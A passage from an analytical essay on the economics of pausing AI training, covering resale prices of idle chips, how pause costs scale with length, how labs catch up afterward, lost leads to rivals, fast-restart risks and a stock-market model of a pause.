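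This case suggests that a second use can limit how far prices fall. Gamers still wanted the cards, and mining equipment made up only a little over a quarter of the GPU market. Inference could do the same for AI chips, but training may account for a larger share of their use. The early sales also suggest that negotiations over a treaty could push down the price of AI chips long before the treaty took effect.

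**Mining machines after China's ban.** Bitcoin mining uses specialized machines that can do nothing else. When China banned mining in 2021, owners there had to sell their machines or move them abroad. Harper's *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Hit Hard In Response to China Ban* reports that prices for the Antminer S9, an older machine, fell almost as much in North America as in China, but by only 18% in a group of former Soviet countries that includes Kazakhstan and Russia. The S19 figures come from Forkast, which reports few buyers even at the lower price.

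The ban only partly caused the fall in machine prices, which had peaked in March and were already falling. Bitcoin also lost value that spring. Machine prices began to recover in July, when the S19 gained 12% in Harper's index. By early September, the network's computing power was up by as much as 55% from its low in early July, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021).

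The machines recovered their value because owners could move them abroad. Hashrate Index's *The Great Hashrate Migration Is Underway* describes owners hurrying to move them to the United States, Central Asia and elsewhere, losing profit every day the machines stood idle. Bitcoin also pays a fixed number of new coins to whoever is mining, so each machine outside China earned more when the Chinese ones switched off. AI chips have no such mechanism, and a universal halt would leave no country where owners could resume training. The ban is therefore a better guide to a halt in one country than to a universal one, although AI chips, unlike mining machines, can do other work.

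Manufacturers reacted to the two mining shocks in different ways. Bitmain, which makes the Antminer, stopped selling machines for immediate delivery when second-hand ones flooded the market (Dou, 2021, *Bitmain Halts Sales After China's Tighter Rules*). That supported the price of old machines. Quarterly shipments of graphics cards fell from 13.4 million to 10.4 million in the spring of 2022, according to Wccftech, but the average price of a new card also fell, from $643 to $529. Chipmakers in a training halt could cut output, prices or both.

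**Idle AI data centers in China.** AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review's Caiwei Chen. Chinese news outlets had reported that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Owners had expected to rent chips to companies training AI models, but that business had become risky. TechSpot reports that, according to a trader involved in data center projects, many people were selling GPUs and few were buying, though prices had stabilized.

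This is the only one of the three cases that involves AI data centers, and it shows that chips built for training aren't automatically reused for inference. But the cause was speculative overbuilding, not a halt, and US export controls may have supported prices by making new Nvidia chips hard to get. It also happened before coding agents greatly increased demand for inference. The 80% figure is an upper estimate for new facilities, not for China's whole fleet.

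### One lab, one project or everyone

If a lab with 5% of the world's AI chips halts alone and rents them all out, Gan's square-root assumption implies that rental prices fall by only about 2.5%. Its rivals keep buying new chips, so the lab's existing chips lose value at the usual rate of about 33% a year, which the lab cannot slow.

A joint international project that was the only large buyer of chips for training would have much more influence over rents and over how fast its chips became obsolete. If it rented out its whole fleet during a halt, it would push down the rents it hoped to earn. If it kept ordering new chips, it would preserve chipmakers' factories and skills for a restart but make its existing fleet obsolete sooner. If it stopped ordering, it would save money and slow the improvement of chips, though business customers would still support some progress.

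If everyone halted, no rival could overtake the project, so obsolescence would matter mainly because it lowered what the project's old chips could earn or sell for. After the halt, the project could buy better chips for less than it would have paid before.

A universal halt could be better or worse for owners than either of these, depending on how it affected the supply of chips. The table assumes owners may still use their chips for inference.

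| Who halts, and on what terms | Rents at the start | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | Almost unchanged | Continues at the present rate |
| Joint project that keeps ordering chips | Fall if it rents out its fleet | Continues, perhaps near the present rate |
| Joint project that stops ordering chips | Fall if it rents out its fleet | Probably slows after designs already under way |
| Everyone, with no limits on new chips | Fall, perhaps by a third or more | Continues, probably more slowly |
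| Everyone, with a ban on better chips | Fall, perhaps by a third or more | Largely stops once existing designs are plentiful |

A universal training ban that lets chipmakers keep improving and selling their products is the worst of these arrangements for owners of old chips. Adding a ban on better chips would preserve more of the old chips' value, but users would go without the cheaper computing that new chips would have brought.

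## Do long pauses cost disproportionately more than short ones?

Short halts look cheap, but long ones seem to destroy a lab's investment in its chips. After a month's halt, a lab restarts with almost the same fleet. But if $4 billion worth of chips stand idle for four years while computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, new hardware that does the same work will cost only about $800 million at the restart. It will also do almost four times as much work per watt, so the old chips may not be worth the power they use. Their warranties will have run out, and some will probably fail to start. After eight years, the fleet could be close to scrap, judging by the V100's $60 resale price.

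Long halts cost disproportionately more only if doubling a halt's length more than doubles its cost. Chips lose the same value during a halt whether they are idle or working, so the cost of the halt is the lost earnings. Most of those earnings would have come early, because a chip's rent falls as it ages.

### A fleet that stays the same size

Suppose the owner buys no chips during the halt and leaves all the existing ones idle. At user cost, a fleet worth V earns (r + d)V a year at first, and its net rent then falls at the rate d. Discounted at the interest rate r, the earnings lost over T years are

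loss = V × (1 − e^(−(r + d)T)).

The table gives the loss as a share of the fleet's value at the start of the halt. Interest is 10% in both cases, so r + d is 0.5 when chips lose 33% of their value a year and 0.3 when they lose 18%.

| Length of halt | Total loss, r + d = 0.5 | Loss in the last month | Total loss, r + d = 0.3 | Loss in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 4.1% | 2% | 2.5% |
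| 6 months | 22% | 3.3% | 14% | 2.2% |
| 1 year | 39% | 2.6% | 26% | 1.9% |
| 2 years | 63% | 1.6% | 45% | 1.4% |
| 4 years | 86% | 0.6% | 70% | 0.8% |

Each additional month costs less than the one before, and the total cannot exceed the fleet's value. For the $4 billion fleet in the fast case, the first year costs $1.6 billion, the second $950 million, and the third and fourth together $930 million.

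The faster chips become obsolete, the less a long halt costs relative to a short one. A four-year halt costs 2.2 times as much as a one-year halt in the fast case and 2.7 times as much in the slow case. If a general halt slowed chip progress, the cost would be closer to proportional to the halt's length, but each of the early months would cost less.

In the formula, rents fall forever, but a real chip eventually reaches its shutdown point. The always-busy H100 in the earlier resale example is worth $44,300 when new and earns more than its running costs for 8.8 years. Leaving it idle from the start would cost 34% of that value over one year, 58% over two and 85% over four. A halt of 8.8 years would cost its full value, and a longer one would cost nothing more.

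At a site short of power, the owner might replace the chip after only four years. A four-year halt would then use up its whole working life, but this could raise the loss only from 85% to 100%. Failures at restart matter even less after a long halt, because the chips are worth so little by then. If a tenth of the fleet failed after four years, the owner would lose about 2% of the fleet's original value.

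### When purchases continue

The limit on the loss disappears if the owner keeps buying chips and leaves those idle too. Spending is growing fast enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that capital spending at five hyperscalers had grown 70% a year since OpenAI released that model in 2023. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% in a year. The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine cloud companies to more than double in 2026, to $957 billion, and to grow another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. (Capital spending includes buildings as well as chips.)

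The next table starts with the same $4 billion fleet, with r + d at 0.5. In the two columns with growth, the owner is spending $3.5 billion a year on chips when the halt begins, and that spending grows by 60% a year. The fleet's value also grows by 60% a year as long as purchases continue. With constant spending, $1.6 billion a year keeps the fleet's value at $4 billion.

| Length of halt | No purchases | Constant spending | 60% growth, purchases stop after a year | 60% growth throughout |
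|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 6 months | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1 year | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 4 years | $3.5 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.9 billion | $18.3 billion |

If spending on chips keeps growing throughout the halt, a four-year halt costs 7.6 times as much as a one-year halt. In this example, each additional month adds more to the cost, in present value, than the month before whenever chip spending grows faster than the interest rate.

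Of the $18.3 billion, $14.9 billion comes from chips bought after the halt began. New purchases soon outweigh an existing fleet in practice, too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chips wore out.

No company would choose to buy chips for four years and leave them in their boxes, but contracts it cannot cancel may force it to. AI labs have signed such contracts for computing. Chipmakers also make commitments far ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Such commitments are mostly promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to hold its customers to their orders.

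Owners might also keep buying because they expect the halt to end soon. In this example, a two-year halt that governments extended a month at a time would cost $5.9 billion if owners kept buying throughout, while a four-year halt announced at the outset would cost $3.5 billion if owners could stop buying at once.

### What a company gains by waiting to buy

A company that hasn't yet bought its chips can profit from obsolescence. If it planned to spend $4 billion at the start of a two-year halt but waits until the end, the same computing power will cost $1.8 billion. It saves about $2.5 billion in present value, which is also what the owner of an existing $4 billion fleet loses by idling it for two years. The company gives up what the chips would have earned, but in a competitive market those earnings would only just have covered the user cost, so it loses little overall. If chips are scarce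 and rents are above user cost, it loses the difference.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when waiting for a better computer gets a calculation done sooner. The paper is partly a joke (a footnote says it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound. It takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine and the researchers wait s months before buying, they finish after

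s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If a job would take N months when started today, researchers finish it soonest by waiting 26 × ln(N/26) months before starting. For a 41.2-month job, that means waiting a year and then computing for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months. They should start any job shorter than 26 months immediately.

At Epoch AI's rate of hardware progress, waiting for better chips makes a training run finish sooner only if the run would otherwise take more than 30 months. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a halt cannot make it finish sooner. If a run would take three months now, a lab that waited a year and spent the same money on better hardware would need two months, and would finish 11 months later than if it had started at once.

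Buyers who wait are also betting that computing will keep getting cheaper. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Still, the bet is often right. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites Gottbrath and colleagues, describes a specialized parallel computer for studying stars and reports that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since it was finished.

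### Repeating the same research with fewer chips

A lab whose computing power grows during a pause can catch up to some extent afterward. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the speed of capability research depends on how capable the lab's models are and how much computing it devotes to research, which is a share of its total. If the total grows at a continuous rate G, a lab that starts τ years late can repeat its original research path with a smaller share:

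share needed = original share × e^(−Gτ).

Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months, which is why an eighth of it is enough after a one-year pause, instead of half.

A lab can instead put half its computing back into capability research and make up some lost time. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Research speed rises with the square root of computing. The table applies Gan's equations to pauses at the start of that period.

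| Length of pause | Share needed to repeat the original path | Delay at the finish if the lab uses half | Time from restart to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | 18 months |
| 6 months | 25% | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 years | 0.2% | 31.9 months | 1.9 months |

A one-year pause delays the finish by only about five months. Longer pauses cause somewhat more delay relative to their length. The delay rises from 40% of a six-month pause to 66% of a four-year one, because the lab cannot make up more than the 18 months the work would have taken.

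The result depends on Gan's assumption that computing power quadruples every year whatever the rules of the pause. That fits the leading labs better than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's more recent data, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a lab's computing power grew at that rate, the lab would need a fifth of it, rather than an eighth, to repeat its path after a one-year pause.

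If the lab bought no chips, it would still need half. It could save the money and order everything at the end of the pause, when chips are cheaper, but quadrupling its computing would mean buying three times its existing fleet at once. Delivery might take a long time in a shortage, and after a general halt, the factories might not have made the chips.

Continued purchases therefore help a lab catch up, but they also make a long idle period so expensive. Gan's pauses avoid this tradeoff because the growing fleet is never idle.

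### When a lone halt gives away a lead

A lab or country that halts alone also loses ground to rivals, and this loss can rise suddenly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the output of American models, and the US would provide nothing new to copy once it stopped.

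*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around these estimates. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. This borrowing closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. The follower catches up after 12 months, or after 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

On these figures, the US would still be ahead after an 11-month halt but not after a 13-month one. If being overtaken is very harmful, the extra two months could matter more than the first 11. This is a good reason to think a long unilateral halt does disproportionate harm, but it has nothing to do with chip obsolescence, because rivals would gain just as much ground if chips never became obsolete. A lab whose closest competitor is only a few weeks behind could lose its lead in a short halt.

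If both countries halt together, neither openly gains ground. But Gan points out that if their computing keeps growing, the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country needs to reach the frozen frontier after secretly restarting. In the model, the trailing country would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause and only 5.74 months two years into it. That leaves the other country less time to respond, so preventing a secret restart takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for the first 18.9 months of the pause, or for the first 31.8 months if it costs half as much. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is more general. It too depends on continued growth in computing. With a constant stock of chips, the catch-up time would not shrink in this way.

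### Could the restart be too fast?

Catching up limits a lab's losses from a pause, but it could make the next stage of AI development more dangerous. In the table above, 18 months of progress takes less than two months after a four-year pause, which leaves little time to test one model before the next arrives. AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement broke down, large amounts of unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff (a burst of AI progress driven by AI doing its own research).

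Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies the objection. Plan A is AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal in which the US and China pause software progress from about 2030 while building many more chips. Forethought reads the plan as implying that computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast. On these figures, a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the added capacity would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt a takeoff.

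Plan A would deter violations by having each country keep its data centers where the other could destroy them in response. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centers, because doing so would invite the destruction of its own and the economic damage would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the rival's AI might still be in dispute.

The objection matters less when the risk without a pause is high. Forethought notes that a faster takeoff can't make things much worse if a takeoff is already 99% likely to cause human extinction. But a large stock of chips could do much more harm if the risk is 10% and slow growth in computing would otherwise have prevented a takeoff altogether.

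In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab later spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability. These results assume that the danger of moving to a stronger model doesn't depend on how quickly the lab moves. People worried about a fast restart think that moving faster is more dangerous. If they are right, even the early pause could increase the risk.

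In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more sympathetic to a brief pause late in development, after labs have built very capable AI but before they fully deploy it. He warns in the abstract that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he thinks a stockpile of unused computing power is one way a pause could backfire.

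Forethought leans toward stopping hardware growth instead. Governments would ban new computing capacity and chip factories, then let software improve slowly. The restart would be less explosive, and owners would stop adding chips to any idle fleet. But better software is easier to steal than chips, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Forethought still argues for starting with the hardware limit, because adding chips later would be easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

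### Why length hardly matters to the stock market model

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (2026), the forum user Charlie_Guthmann asked how much benefit a pause loses per unit of time, and had seen no great analysis of this. In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey published a model of a related question, how a pause would affect share prices. It predicts that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would immediately fall by 27.5% for a one-year pause, 27.8% for two years and 29.6% for four.

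In McCluskey's main scenario, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, which makes computing cheaper and encourages more inference. After the pause, training resumes under regulation that halves progress. McCluskey assumes that, without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040.

Most of the lost revenue in the model comes after the pause. The gap between AI revenue with and without the pause totals about $540 trillion to 2040, before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of that, about a third of 1%, falls in the two pause years, 2028 and 2029. Investors in the model therefore react mainly to slower growth in the 2030s, which the regulation causes whether the pause lasts one year or four. The fall ranges from 24.5% to 30.3% depending on how strict the regulation is, and it varies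 less with the length of the pause.

Part of the initial fall is also temporary. McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first, partly because some will have to sell shares they bought with borrowed money. A year later, the index is down 17.6%. Shares in companies outside AI fall 12% at first but are down less than 1% after a year.

McCluskey's figure for the immediate fall is $20 trillion, and idle chips could explain only a small part of it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the lifetime capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at just over $2 trillion, including warehouses and other buildings. Even if all of that had bought chips and a pause made them worthless, the loss would be about a tenth of the $20 trillion.

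By 2028 the fleet will be larger, and a larger share of it will be new. If half of the capital spending that TrendForce expects goes to servers, and servers lose a third of their value each year, the hyperscalers' servers would be worth roughly $1 trillion when the pause begins. Leaving all of them idle for two years would cost about $630 billion, or 3% of the $20 trillion fall. McCluskey's pause allows inference, so the actual share would be smaller. Most of the fall comes from lower expectations of future profits. Chipmakers, for example, lose $4.5 trillion because investors expect them to sell fewer chips.

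McCluskey calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. The most important here is that regulation would be equally strict after a one-year pause and a four-year pause. If governments lifted all restrictions after a short pause but imposed permanent limits after a long one, the length of the pause would matter much more. McCluskey considers a pause more likely than most people do, has bet on one in prediction markets and has been selling some AI shares.

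Readers raised other objections. One thought it was a mistake for the model to equate the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI companies moves to the next-best investment. Another argued that AI companies' valuations depend on replacing human workers on a huge scale, so a forecast should include the public's reaction to mass layoffs. A third doubted that two years would be long enough to make advanced AI safe and asked what a moratorium of several decades would cost, but the model tests no pause longer than four years.
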